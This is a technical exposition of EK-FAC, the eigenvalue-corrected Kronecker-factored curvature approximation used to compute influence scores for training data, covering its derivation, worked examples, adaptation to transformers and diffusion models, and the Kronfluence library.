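K-FAC's inverse rescales a gradient along the columns of Q_A ⊗ Q_S, which form the Kronecker eigenbasis. The exact inverse of the layer's block rescales it along the block's own eigenvectors. George and colleagues point out that each of the block's eigenvalues equals the mean square of the pseudo-gradient along its eigenvector. K-FAC's eigenvalues don't have this property in general. Each one is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, so in a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, 3,840 numbers determine all 2.36 million eigenvalues.

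### Measuring each eigenvalue

EK-FAC drops the product constraint and measures all 2.36 million eigenvalues individually. Let rₖ be an eigenvector of A and qₚ an eigenvector of S. The pseudo-gradient a ⊗ s has the component (rₖᵀa)(qₚᵀs) along the direction rₖ ⊗ qₚ, and the two methods assign that direction these eigenvalues:

K-FAC: E[(rₖᵀa)²] × E[(qₚᵀs)²]

EK-FAC: E[(rₖᵀa)² (qₚᵀs)²]

EK-FAC's eigenvalue minus K-FAC's is the covariance of the two squares. The covariance is positive when the inputs that strongly activate the pattern rₖ also make the predictions sensitive to changes along qₚ, and K-FAC then gives the direction too little curvature. When strong activation and high sensitivity tend to occur on different inputs, K-FAC gives the direction too much. For the unit in the previous section that is active only when the model is unsure, EK-FAC gives the correct curvature of 0.1, while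 K-FAC gives 0.01.

EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues for a layer also have the same sum as the exact block's eigenvalues, apart from sampling error, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its trace. K-FAC's eigenvalues generally have a different sum. This matters for damping because Grosse and colleagues set each layer's λ to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue, and EK-FAC estimates that mean correctly.

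Each EK-FAC eigenvalue is also the true curvature along some direction of unit length, so it can't exceed the block's largest eigenvalue or fall below its smallest. Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Shampoo*, use this argument to bound the updates of an eigenvalue-corrected version of Shampoo, another optimizer that relies on Kronecker products. K-FAC's eigenvalues can fall outside the range. (Eschenhagen and colleagues credit the correction jointly to George and colleagues and to a 2018 paper by Xialei Liu and colleagues, *Rotate Your Networks*, which aimed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks.)

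### Fitting the eigenvalues

Fitting has three stages, two of which need a pass over the data:

1. Run the data through the model to estimate A and S for every layer, as in K-FAC.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S.
3. Run the data through again with sampled labels, rotate each example's pseudo-gradient into the Kronecker eigenbasis, and average the squares of its components.

One can't merge the two passes, because there is nothing to project onto until the eigenvectors exist. It is convenient to store the new eigenvalues as a matrix Λ in the shape of the weights, with one row per eigenvector of S and one column per eigenvector of A:

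Λ = E[(Q_Sᵀ saᵀ Q_A)²]

where the square applies to each entry separately. For an example that passes through the layer once, the rotated pseudo-gradient is the column Q_Sᵀs times the row (Q_Aᵀa)ᵀ, so code can rotate the two short vectors and never has to rotate a full matrix.

The squaring has to happen before any averaging over examples. Pseudo-gradients of different examples use independently sampled labels and have an expected value of zero, so they mostly cancel when averaged. Averaging them over a batch of B examples before squaring therefore makes the eigenvalues B times too small on average. One variant that George and colleagues tested squares batch averages, but in optimization the learning rate and damping can compensate for much of the change in scale. In attribution with a fixed λ, squaring batch averages would make the damping B times stronger relative to the curvature.

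EK-FAC measures each eigenvalue separately, so its estimates can be noisy. When Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2018 to train networks that estimate their own uncertainty, they found these estimates unstable on small batches, and in their regression experiments they reset the eigenvalues to K-FAC's products every 50 steps. Attribution can average over far more data. If the rotated activations and pseudo-gradients were independent and Gaussian, the typical relative error of an eigenvalue measured on n examples would be √(8/n), or about 3% for 10,000 examples. Real activations may have heavier tails and require more examples for the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that implementations usually sample only one label per input to save time, which adds some error.

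EK-FAC needs modestly more memory than K-FAC. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, Q_A and Q_S take as much space as A and S did, about 10 million numbers, and Λ adds 2.36 million. In total, EK-FAC stores 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights, mostly in Q_S.

### The damped inverse-Hessian-vector product

Let V again be one layer's part of the query gradient, with one row per output and one column per input. EK-FAC approximates the layer's damped IHVP by

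Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ

where ⊘ divides entry by entry and λ is added to every entry of Λ. Reading from the inside out, Q_Sᵀ V Q_A expresses the gradient in the Kronecker eigenbasis, the division rescales each component by its damped curvature, and the outer multiplications by Q_S and Q_Aᵀ return the result to the original coordinates.

Plain damping is exact in this basis, as it is with K-FAC's own eigenvalues, so factored damping is unnecessary. The formula takes four matrix multiplications, or about 18 billion operations for the example layer, while undamped K-FAC takes two.

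The transposes are easy to get wrong. Grosse and colleagues give the formula in two forms that disagree. Their Kronecker form matches the one here, but their matrix form swaps Q_S with Q_Sᵀ and Q_A with Q_Aᵀ. Bae and colleagues derive a consistent version, but they store weights with inputs as rows, so A and S change sides. Since Q_A and Q_S are square, a program with the wrong transposes still returns a matrix of the right shape. A simple way to test the program is to fill Λ with K-FAC's products and set λ to zero. It must then return S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

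V can be the gradient of a training example as well as of a query. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) applies the EK-FAC inverse to each training example's gradient to estimate how far that example shifts the parameters.

The correction rules out a shortcut that K-FAC allows when compressing gradients. Compressing each training gradient into a short vector and storing it helps when scoring many queries against a large corpus. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) split K-FAC's inverse evenly between the query and training gradients, multiplying each by the inverse square root of the curvature. With K-FAC, that inverse square root is itself a Kronecker product, which they could fold into the small matrices that compress the gradients. EK-FAC's eigenvalues do not factor into one part for the inputs and one for the outputs, so a program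 has to rescale the full-size gradient before compressing it.

### Why the measured eigenvalues are the best ones for the matrix

George and colleagues proved that no other choice of eigenvalues in the Kronecker eigenbasis brings the approximation closer to the true block in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Let G stand for one layer's exact block, write Q for Q_A ⊗ Q_S, and let D be any diagonal matrix of candidate eigenvalues. Multiplying by a rotation on either side does not change the Frobenius norm, so

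‖G − QDQᵀ‖² = ‖QᵀGQ − D‖² = Σᵢ ((QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ − Dᵢᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (QᵀGQ)ᵢⱼ²

The last sum doesn't depend on D, because D's off-diagonal entries are all zero. The other sum is zero when each Dᵢᵢ equals (QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ. G is the average of g̃g̃ᵀ, where g̃ is the layer's pseudo-gradient, so (QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ equals E[(Qᵀg̃)ᵢ²], the mean square that EK-FAC measures. K-FAC's eigenvalue products are one possible choice for the diagonal of D, so EK-FAC's error is never larger than K-FAC's.

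The proof holds for any average of gradient products, whichever labels were used to compute the gradients. George and colleagues ran their experiments with the training labels, so they approximated the empirical Fisher. Attribution needs sampled labels instead, and a program that skips the sampling computes the best diagonal for the wrong matrix.

A closer approximation of G does not always give a closer product of the inverse with a gradient, as noted in a footnote in the same paper and, for Shampoo, by Eschenhagen and colleagues. The Frobenius norm and the inverse are sensitive to different errors. In the norm, mistaking a curvature of 100 for 101 is as large an error as mistaking 0 for 1. With λ = 0.01, the first mistake changes the inverse by about 1% and the second changes it by a factor of 101. The influence score uses the inverse, so the theorem is a good reason to expect better scores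 from EK-FAC, but not a proof.

### A case where the correction is exact

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show what the correction can do. Suppose the data contain two equally common kinds of input, and the sign of s is random in both, as the sampled label varies:

- a = (1, 0) with s = ±(2, 0)
- a = (0, 3) with s = ±(0, 1)

Averaging gives A = diag(0.5, 4.5) and S = diag(2, 0.5), where diag denotes a diagonal matrix with the listed entries. Both factors are diagonal, so each vector in the Kronecker eigenbasis corresponds to one of the four weights. The pseudo-gradient a ⊗ s is ±(2, 0, 0, 0) for one kind of input and ±(0, 0, 0, 3) for the other, so the true block is diag(2, 0, 0, 4.5). The table compares this block with K-FAC's product and shows how much each inverse scales a gradient when λ = 0.5.

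| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC | True factor | K-FAC factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.333 |
| input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0.105 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.2 | 0.364 |

EK-FAC reproduces the true columns exactly. K-FAC's worst error is on the weight from input 2 to output 1. Input 2 has the larger activations and output 1 has the larger pseudo-gradients, so K-FAC gives this weight a curvature of 9, twice the largest eigenvalue of the true matrix. But input 2's activation and output 1's pseudo-gradient are never nonzero together, so the true curvature is zero. K-FAC therefore multiplies a gradient along this weight by 0.105 instead of 2, which is 19 times too small. K-FAC's error has a Frobenius norm of 9.3, while the true matrix has a norm of 4.9, so a matrix of zeros would be a closer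 approximation.

This error affects an influence score only if the query and the training example both have gradients along the weight in question. Neither kind of input above does, but rare examples can. Suppose one input in a thousand has a = (0, 1) and s = ±(1, 0). The true curvature for the weight rises to 0.001, while K-FAC's value stays close to 9. If a query has its gradient along the same weight, K-FAC makes the influence of these rare examples about 19 times too small, and they may rank below common examples that matter less. EK-FAC measures the curvature as 0.001 and scores the rare examples correctly. Finding rare examples that explain an unusual behaviour is a major reason people want attribution, so correcting this kind of error is worth an extra pass over the data.

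### A case where the correction changes nothing

The other half of K-FAC's error lies outside the diagonal, where new eigenvalues can't reach it. Take two equally common kinds of input again, with random signs on s:

- a = (2, 1) with s = ±(2, 1)
- a = (2, −1) with s = ±(2, −1)

The off-diagonal entries of aaᵀ are 2 for one kind and −2 for the other, so they cancel, and A = diag(4, 1). S is the same. K-FAC's product is therefore diag(16, 4, 4, 1), and the true block is

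```
G = | 16  0  0  4 |
    |  0  4  4  0 |
    |  0  4  4  0 |
    |  4  0  0  1 |
```

The diagonal already matches K-FAC's, so EK-FAC leaves K-FAC's matrix unchanged, and both miss the four off-diagonal entries of 4. These entries arise because the product of the two activations is positive exactly when the product of the two pseudo-gradients is. The squares don't show this dependence, because each activation and each pseudo-gradient has the same magnitude for both kinds of input.

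A step along the gradient v = (0, 1, −1, 0) raises the weight from input 1 to output 2 and lowers the weight from input 2 to output 1 by the same amount. For both kinds of input, this step moves the layer's output at right angles to s, so the predictions stay the same to first order. The true curvature along v is therefore zero, and with λ = 1 the damped inverse should return v unchanged. EK-FAC assigns a curvature of 4 to both weights, so it divides v by 5. It also divides by 5 along (0, 1, 1, 0), where the true curvature is 8 and it should divide by 9. Each measured eigenvalue of 4 is the average of the true eigenvalues, 0 and 8.

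Hong and colleagues make the general point that EK-FAC corrects the scale of each coordinate but not its direction, and ignores any coupling between coordinates. Better estimates of A and S would not help in this example. When reshaped to match the weights, every direction in a Kronecker eigenbasis is a single column times a single row. The direction (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes a 2-by-2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, which is not a column times a row. This direction is an eigenvector of G, and the only one with its eigenvalue (up to length and sign), so no Kronecker eigenbasis can be an eigenbasis of G.

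This also undermines an error bound in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). The derivation assumes that the true matrix and EK-FAC's approximation have the same eigenvectors, so the bound depends only on the gap between their eigenvalues. If they did have the same eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues would be correct up to sampling noise, and there would be almost no error to bound. The error that remains in practice arises because the eigenvectors differ, which the assumption rules out.

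A small change to the example produces the problem with inverses that George and colleagues warned about. Suppose half of all inputs have a and s both equal to zero, and the other half are divided between the two kinds above. The entries of the true block halve, so its diagonal is (8, 2, 2, 0.5), which EK-FAC reproduces. A and S also halve, so K-FAC's product shrinks to a quarter, diag(4, 1, 1, 0.25). EK-FAC is now closer to the true matrix, with a Frobenius error of 4 against 5.8. But with λ = 1, the correct inverse still returns v unchanged, while EK-FAC divides it by 3 and K-FAC only by 2. K-FAC's whole damped inverse is also closer to the correct one, with a Frobenius error of 0.67 against 0.79, because its eigenvalues are too small, which happens to offset part of the error in direction.

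Part of this behaviour is systematic. For any matrix M with only positive eigenvalues and any direction u of unit length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

uᵀM⁻¹u ≥ 1 / (uᵀMu)

If M is the layer's true block plus λI and u is a direction in the Kronecker eigenbasis, the right-hand side is EK-FAC's factor for u, and the left-hand side is the corresponding diagonal entry of the true inverse. EK-FAC's factors are therefore never larger than the true diagonal entries, and they are smaller wherever a direction is coupled to others. For gradients that mix several directions, the result can be too large or too small, as (0, 1, 1, 0) shows. K-FAC's factors have no such consistent bias, and their errors can add to the error in direction or offset it.

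How much this matters depends on how strong the couplings are in trained networks. George and colleagues plotted the correlations between gradient components for 250 weights in the second layer of a small MNIST network, and the components were far less correlated in the Kronecker eigenbasis than in the original coordinates. That supports using a diagonal approximation in the eigenbasis, but a visual check of one small block is weak evidence about a large model. They also tracked the eigenvalues of one autoencoder layer during training and found that EK-FAC's stayed much closer to the true ones than K-FAC's did. In that experiment, however, they fixed the eigenbasis at the start, and only EK-FAC updated its eigenvalues as the weights changed. Much of the gap may therefore come from K-FAC's outdated eigenvalues, which are not a problem in attribution because the weights stay fixed.

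EK-FAC can refresh its eigenvalues with little compute, which was one of its main advantages as an optimizer. On an MNIST autoencoder and two convolutional networks, it lowered the training loss faster per epoch than K-FAC when both methods only occasionally recomputed the parts that take the most compute. Attribution benefits only from the better eigenvalues, and direct comparisons give different results on how much they help. Hong and colleagues trace most of K-FAC's error in small digit classifiers to its eigenvalues, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores on a GPT-2-style language model.

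## Fitting EK-FAC to transformers and the restriction to MLP layers

Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC for networks in which each example passes through a layer once. Language models are transformers, which instead split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and apply the same weights to every token. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which let each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to four transformers, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and used it to score training sequences of 512 tokens.

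### Summing gradients over tokens

For a sequence of T tokens, the pseudo-gradient of an MLP weight matrix is a sum with one term per token:

g̃ = Σₜ g̃ₜ, with g̃ₜ = aₜ ⊗ sₜ

Here aₜ and sₜ are the layer's activations and pseudo-gradient at token t. Multiplying out the sum in the layer's block of G gives

E[g̃g̃ᵀ] = Σₜ E[g̃ₜg̃ₜᵀ] + Σₜ≠ᵤ E[g̃ₜg̃ᵤᵀ]

If the tokens' terms are independent and have the same distribution, the cross terms vanish because pseudo-gradients average to zero, so the block is T times the single-token block. If the terms are all identical, g̃ is T times g̃₁, so the block is T² times the single-token block. For 512 tokens, these factors are 512 and 262,144.

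Grosse and colleagues expect the correlation between tokens to vary across directions in weight space. Directions related to grammatical roles may be largely independent from token to token, while those related to a document's topic may be correlated over long distances. If the correlation were the same in every direction, one could fit K-FAC to single tokens and multiply by a constant.

The labels at different positions are sampled independently, so the pseudo-gradients of two tokens are correlated only if both tokens affect the same prediction. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so each token's output there affects only its own prediction, and the cross terms between tokens average to zero. In earlier layers, attention carries a token's output to later positions, so many tokens can affect the same prediction and the cross terms need not average to zero.

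Earlier extensions of K-FAC to image and recurrent networks handled such correlations with extra probabilistic assumptions, but Grosse and colleagues were not sure that these hold for transformers. They used the two stages of EK-FAC instead. First they fitted A and S as if every token were a separate example, and computed the eigenvectors. Then they fitted the eigenvalues to the exact pseudo-gradient of each sequence, summed over its tokens before squaring:

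Λ = E[(Q_Sᵀ (Σₜ sₜaₜᵀ) Q_A)²]

This can correct very large errors. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and suppose s is either +1 at every token of a sequence or −1 at every token. The first input is always 1, and the second is randomly 2 or −2 at each token. Then A = diag(1, 4), so K-FAC fitted to single tokens gives the second weight four times the curvature of the first. Over 512 tokens, the first weight's gradient adds up to ±512, whose square is 262,144. The second weight's gradient mostly cancels, leaving a mean square of 4 × 512 = 2,048. The first weight's true curvature is therefore 128 times the second's, and EK-FAC measures both correctly.

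However, the second stage corrects only the diagonal in the Kronecker eigenbasis. The fit can still miss large off-diagonal terms if the correlations between tokens don't line up with that basis, as Grosse and colleagues point out. Suppose that every sequence has two tokens, with activations (2, 0) and then (0, 1), and that the layer again has one output. If s has independent random signs at the two tokens, the true block is diag(4, 1). If s has the same random sign at both, every summed gradient is ±(2, 1) and the true block is

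```
G = | 4  2 |
    | 2  1 |
```

A, S and the measured eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so EK-FAC produces diag(4, 1) for both. In the second case, a step along (1, −2) has zero curvature because its effects at the two tokens cancel. With λ = 1, the damped inverse should return (1, −2) unchanged, but EK-FAC returns (0.2, −1).

### The summed loss and the sampled next tokens

Training code often averages the loss over the T tokens in a sequence, but the fit requires the sum. Averaging divides both the loss and G by T. It also divides each pseudo-gradient by T, so the product of two pseudo-gradients shrinks by T². For a 512-token sequence, an estimate built from averaged losses would therefore be 512 times smaller than G for the averaged loss. As with averaging over a batch, this mistake distorts the damping if λ is fixed, but if λ is proportional to each layer's mean eigenvalue, it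 only rescales all scores by the same factor.

To compute the pseudo-gradients, a program feeds the real text to the model and samples a label at each position from the model's predicted distribution over next tokens. The sampled token is used only as a label, so if the text is "Water is composed of hydrogen" and the program samples "wet" after "Water is", the next input is still "composed". The inputs stay real because G is an average over the training inputs, and the input to each prediction consists of the real tokens before it, though Grosse and colleagues concede that the mismatch may look odd. Sampling whole sequences from the model would instead estimate the Fisher matrix of the model as a distribution over complete texts.

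### Leaving out the attention weights

Grosse and colleagues computed influences only for the MLP weights. They treated the attention weights, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the layer-normalisation parameters as fixed. They did this for simplicity, and expected the omission to be tolerable because most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledged that the restriction probably misses some patterns of influence.

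Restricting EK-FAC to MLP layers still ignores a third of the weights in a standard transformer's attention and MLP layers. With vectors of length 768, each pair of these layers has 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million MLP weights. The second reason for the restriction applies mainly to queries about facts. Other abilities depend heavily on attention, which determines which earlier tokens affect a prediction. For example, induction heads in attention layers find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A training document that mainly strengthened this copying could matter a great deal to a query and still get a low score.

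Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, including attention would add terms to the influence score without changing the MLP terms. One could measure the effect of the restriction to MLP layers by ranking the same training sequences with and without the attention terms. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include attention weights, but they were designed to answer other questions.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits EK-FAC to individual attention heads, including induction heads, to trace them to training data. The dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector determines how much one token attends to another (this query is unrelated to the query in attribution). A head computes these vectors with two separate weight matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so treating the matrices as independent would miss an important dependence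 between them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* therefore stacks them into a single layer before fitting EK-FAC. Both matrices multiply the same token vectors, so they can share one A, and the larger S includes correlations between the gradients of the query and key vectors.

Sindlinger and colleagues say their K-FAC approximation covers the linear layers of a GPT-2-style model, which normally include the weight matrices in attention. Their study compares attribution methods, but it doesn't compare different choices of which weights to include.

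Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared influence scores from different parts of the network. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters, discarded the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and trained again. Scores from the middle attention layers were generally more useful than scores from the embeddings, which earlier work had recommended, so attention weights contain useful information about influence, at least for finding noisy examples. But they used simpler methods than EK-FAC and compared attention with the embeddings and the output layer, so their results do not show what an MLP-only score misses.

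Grosse and colleagues note that G can't model how induction heads form, because it treats the network as linear in its parameters. Even if EK-FAC were extended to attention weights, it might therefore identify data that strengthen an existing head without explaining how the head arose.

### Storage and the extra split for the largest model

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues need this much extra storage per weight:

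(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

For the 768 by 3,072 layer, this gives the 5.25 mentioned earlier (0.25 + 4 + 1). The ratio is the same for any matrix with one side four times as long as the other, a common shape in MLPs, and falls to 3 for a square matrix. Attention matrices are often square, so they need less extra storage per weight than MLP matrices.

For a 52-billion-parameter model with two thirds of its weights in MLP matrices of the usual shape, EK-FAC has to store about 180 billion numbers, or 730 gigabytes at 4 bytes each.

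To save memory on their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each. They divided a layer's inputs into two halves, did the same with its outputs, and set all correlations between halves to zero. This halves the storage for the eigenvectors and lowers the ratio from 5.25 to 3.125. It also cuts the time needed to find the eigenvectors to about a quarter, because that time grows with the cube of the matrix size. (Grosse and colleagues count two blocks per layer in the resulting curvature matrix. The Kronecker product of the split factors actually has four, one for each pairing of an input half with an output half.)

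The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so the discarded correlations need not be small. Grosse and colleagues tested the split on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries and found only a slight drop in correlation with the scores from full EK-FAC. They needed the split only for the 52-billion-parameter model, where the drop could be different.

### Dividing a score among layers and tokens

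Each layer's term in the influence score splits further, because a training gradient is a sum over tokens. The result is one number for every combination of layer and token:

influence ≈ −Σₗ Σₜ qₗᵀ (Ĝₗ + λₗI)⁻¹ rₗ,ₜ

Here qₗ is layer l's part of the query gradient, rₗ,ₜ is token t's contribution to the training gradient in that layer, and Ĝₗ is the EK-FAC approximation of the layer's block.

Grosse and colleagues used the layer totals to study how influence is distributed across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential sequences for each, influence was spread almost evenly. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for queries involving famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for those involving mathematics, programming and translation. The 810-million-parameter model showed roughly similar but less consistent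 patterns.

Grosse and colleagues also re-ranked the 10,000 most influential sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences from the lower and upper thirds contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence from the middle third did not, but it discussed several other economic indicators. They conclude that computing influence on the last layer alone, a common shortcut, is likely to miss important patterns.

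These layer totals depend on choices in the approximation, including the damping. The exact inverse of G also has cross-layer terms, which belong to pairs of layers and can't naturally be assigned to a single layer. Because λ is proportional to each layer's mean eigenvalue, multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a constant would leave its contribution to the score unchanged. This normalisation may partly explain the even spread across layers, and using a single λ for the whole network could distribute the totals differently.

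Token contributions are harder to interpret. The activations at a token contain information from earlier tokens, and the gradients contain information from later ones, so a token's contribution does not measure the effect of having that token in the text. For instance, if attention gathers a sentence's content at a punctuation mark, that mark may get a large share of the influence. The contributions also appear one position early, so the influence of learning to predict "George" after "President" is assigned to "President". Grosse and colleagues found token contributions useful for identifying the influential part of a sequence, but learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative values.

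Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues marked a sequence as spurious when the L2 norm of its token influences was more than two thirds of their L1 norm. They could not tell whether such sequences reflected errors in the method or real influence.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also tries defining a token's influence as the effect of erasing it, with separate definitions for its roles as prediction target and input. Erasing a target token means dropping its term from the loss. Shifting the parameters slightly along the query's IHVP and measuring the change in each token's log-probability estimates this effect for all tokens at once, with only an extra forward pass. Erasing an input token means setting its embedding to zero, and two backward passes are enough to estimate the effect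 for every token. In a training sequence about water and hydrogen fuel, the simpler method highlighted the word "of" in "Water is composed of hydrogen". Under the erasure definitions, "water" had the most influence as an input and "hydrogen" had the most as a target.

### Convolutions and the expand and reduce variants

Convolutional layers reuse weights across positions, as transformer layers do, and their gradients are also sums of outer products, with one term per position in the image. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) treats both kinds of layer as linear layers with shared weights and distinguishes two ways to apply K-FAC to them.

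K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example, which is how Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S. K-FAC-reduce combines the positions before forming the factors:

expand: A = E[average of aₘaₘᵀ over positions], S = E[Σₘ sₘsₘᵀ]

reduce: A = E[āāᵀ], S = E[s₊s₊ᵀ]

where m runs over positions, ā is the average activation vector and s₊ is the sum of the pseudo-gradients.

Each variant is exact for one kind of linear network with squared error. Expand is exact when each position has its own loss term and positions don't interact, because then there are no cross terms to drop. Reduce is exact when the network sums or averages the positions before computing a single loss. Every position then has the same pseudo-gradient s, so Σₘ aₘ ⊗ s equals (Σₘ aₘ) ⊗ s. A language model has a loss term for every token, as in the expand setting, but attention makes the positions interact. Eschenhagen and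 colleagues note that the exactness result fails even for very simple transformers.

Reduce needs less computation than expand. On an implementation of GPT-2, it computed the curvature in 70% of the time. The two variants train networks about equally well. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained an image transformer to a fixed accuracy in 72% of the reference optimizer's steps with expand and 76% with reduce. For a network that predicts properties of molecules, expand took 51% of the steps and reduce took 49%. Benzing's experiments suggest, however, that similar training speed is weak evidence of similar accuracy, and the two variants differed considerably when used for attribution.

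### K-FAC for diffusion models

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) adapts K-FAC and EK-FAC to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. During training, the model receives an image with a random amount of noise added and is trained to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error, averaged over noise levels. These networks combine linear layers, convolutions and attention, and K-FAC can treat all of them as layers with shared weights.

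The loss has no class labels to sample, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead sample an equivalent target by adding standard Gaussian noise to the model's prediction. They compute pseudo-gradients with this target in place of the true noise. This estimates the Gauss-Newton matrix, whereas using the true noise gives the empirical Fisher. They recommend EK-FAC with the expand variant and sampled targets.

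The experiments used CIFAR-10, a two-class subset called CIFAR-2, and ArtBench, a dataset of artworks. The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for predicting how the loss on generated images changes after retraining, with each method's damping tuned for the best result. TRAK compresses gradients with random projections and uses the empirical Fisher. D-TRAK uses other loss functions that have no theoretical justification but raised the LDS in earlier tests. CLIP similarity compares images using a separate model's embeddings. The last row uses one retrained model per subset to predict the average over several, as a reference for what is achievable.

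| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| D-TRAK | 0.209 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| TRAK | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| Retraining one model | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

EK-FAC was the best attribution method on all three datasets and depended less on tuning. With a default λ on CIFAR-2, its score fell only to 0.262, while D-TRAK's fell to 0.001. This helps in practice because tuning λ against the LDS requires retraining the model many times. EK-FAC still scored well below the reference on the two CIFAR datasets.

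Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed the most influential images and retrained. On CIFAR-2, removing the top 10% according to EK-FAC raised the loss on generated images by 0.0044, compared with 0.0022 for removing random images. On CIFAR-10, the results for EK-FAC and D-TRAK were too close to distinguish.

An experiment on CIFAR-2 shows how much each part of the approximation matters. These scores are also LDS values with tuned damping:

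| Variant and targets | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| expand, sampled targets | 0.206 | 0.267 |
| reduce, sampled targets | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| expand, training targets | 0.176 | 0.252 |
| reduce, training targets | 0.062 | not tested |

The eigenvalue correction helped in every case tested, a clearer gain than Sindlinger and colleagues found on language models. Sampling the targets made only a small difference with EK-FAC. The choice between expand and reduce mattered much more, even after the correction. If the program measures the eigenvalues on exact gradients for both variants, the variants differ only in their eigenvectors, so the gap between 0.267 and 0.188 shows how much a poor eigenbasis can reduce accuracy. The experiment covered one small image model, so the result may not carry over to language models.

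A better curvature matrix would not fix every problem in this setting. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tried to predict changes in a standard lower bound on the log-probability of generating an image. On CIFAR-2, EK-FAC scored 0.136 when they used the gradient of that bound, as the theory prescribes, and 0.271 when they used the gradient of the training loss instead. The influence scores also predicted too often that removing data would lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raised it.

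## Open implementations and the choices they leave to the user

The formulas for EK-FAC are short, but writing working code is harder. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* points out that a bug-free K-FAC implementation is not trivial to write and that existing ones often leave their details undocumented. Most people who want influence scores therefore start from an open library. Kronfluence, a PyTorch library, implements the method of Grosse and colleagues. Its README lists Juhan Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif as the main contributors.

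The current version of Kronfluence is 1.0.1, and the last update was on 17 July 2024, according to the package tracker DepScope's *kronfluence* page. Some copies of the README still warn that the library has had no stable release, but the warning predates version 1.0.0. The 1.0.1 changelog, reproduced on Safety CLI's *Kronfluence* page, includes a fix for a bug in the factors of the OpenWebText example, after which the developers updated all the example's results.

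### One Kronfluence run from start to finish

The example in Kronfluence's *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* uses an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 10 outputs. The classifier has 2.9 million weights and biases, so the full matrix G would have about 8.5 trillion entries.

The user first writes a task class that defines the training loss and the measurement, which is the quantity f in the influence formula. The measurement can be the training loss or another function, such as the correct digit's logit minus the next highest logit.

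A call to `prepare_model` then wraps the supported layers so that the library can record what enters each layer and what gradient comes back to its output. Kronfluence supports `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d`, PyTorch's modules for linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions. After that, `fit_all_factors` runs the fitting stages and `compute_pairwise_scores` does the rest. For this network, the stages need the following work and storage:

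| Stage | Work | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the covariances A and S | one pass over the fitting data | 6.9 million |
| Find their eigenvectors | one decomposition per matrix | 6.9 million |
| Fit the eigenvalues Λ | a second pass over the fitting data | 2.9 million |
| Precondition the queries | one gradient per query and four matrix multiplications per layer | 2.9 million per query |
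| Take dot products | one pass over the training data per batch of queries | one per pair of query and training example |

Scoring requires keeping only the eigenvectors and Λ, which together take up 39 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. The query gradients take up much more, 12 gigabytes for the example's batch of 1,024 queries. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bergson*, their paper on a competing library, that Kronfluence has no on-disk store for training gradients, so each new batch of queries needs another pass over the training set. With MNIST's 10,000 test images as queries, that means ten passes over 60,000 training images. Larger batches reduce the number of passes, and Kronfluence can save memory by compressing gradients with a low-rank approximation.

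The dot products don't require the full training gradients. If an example passes through a layer once, its gradient there is daᵀ, and the gradient's dot product with a preconditioned query matrix U is dᵀUa.

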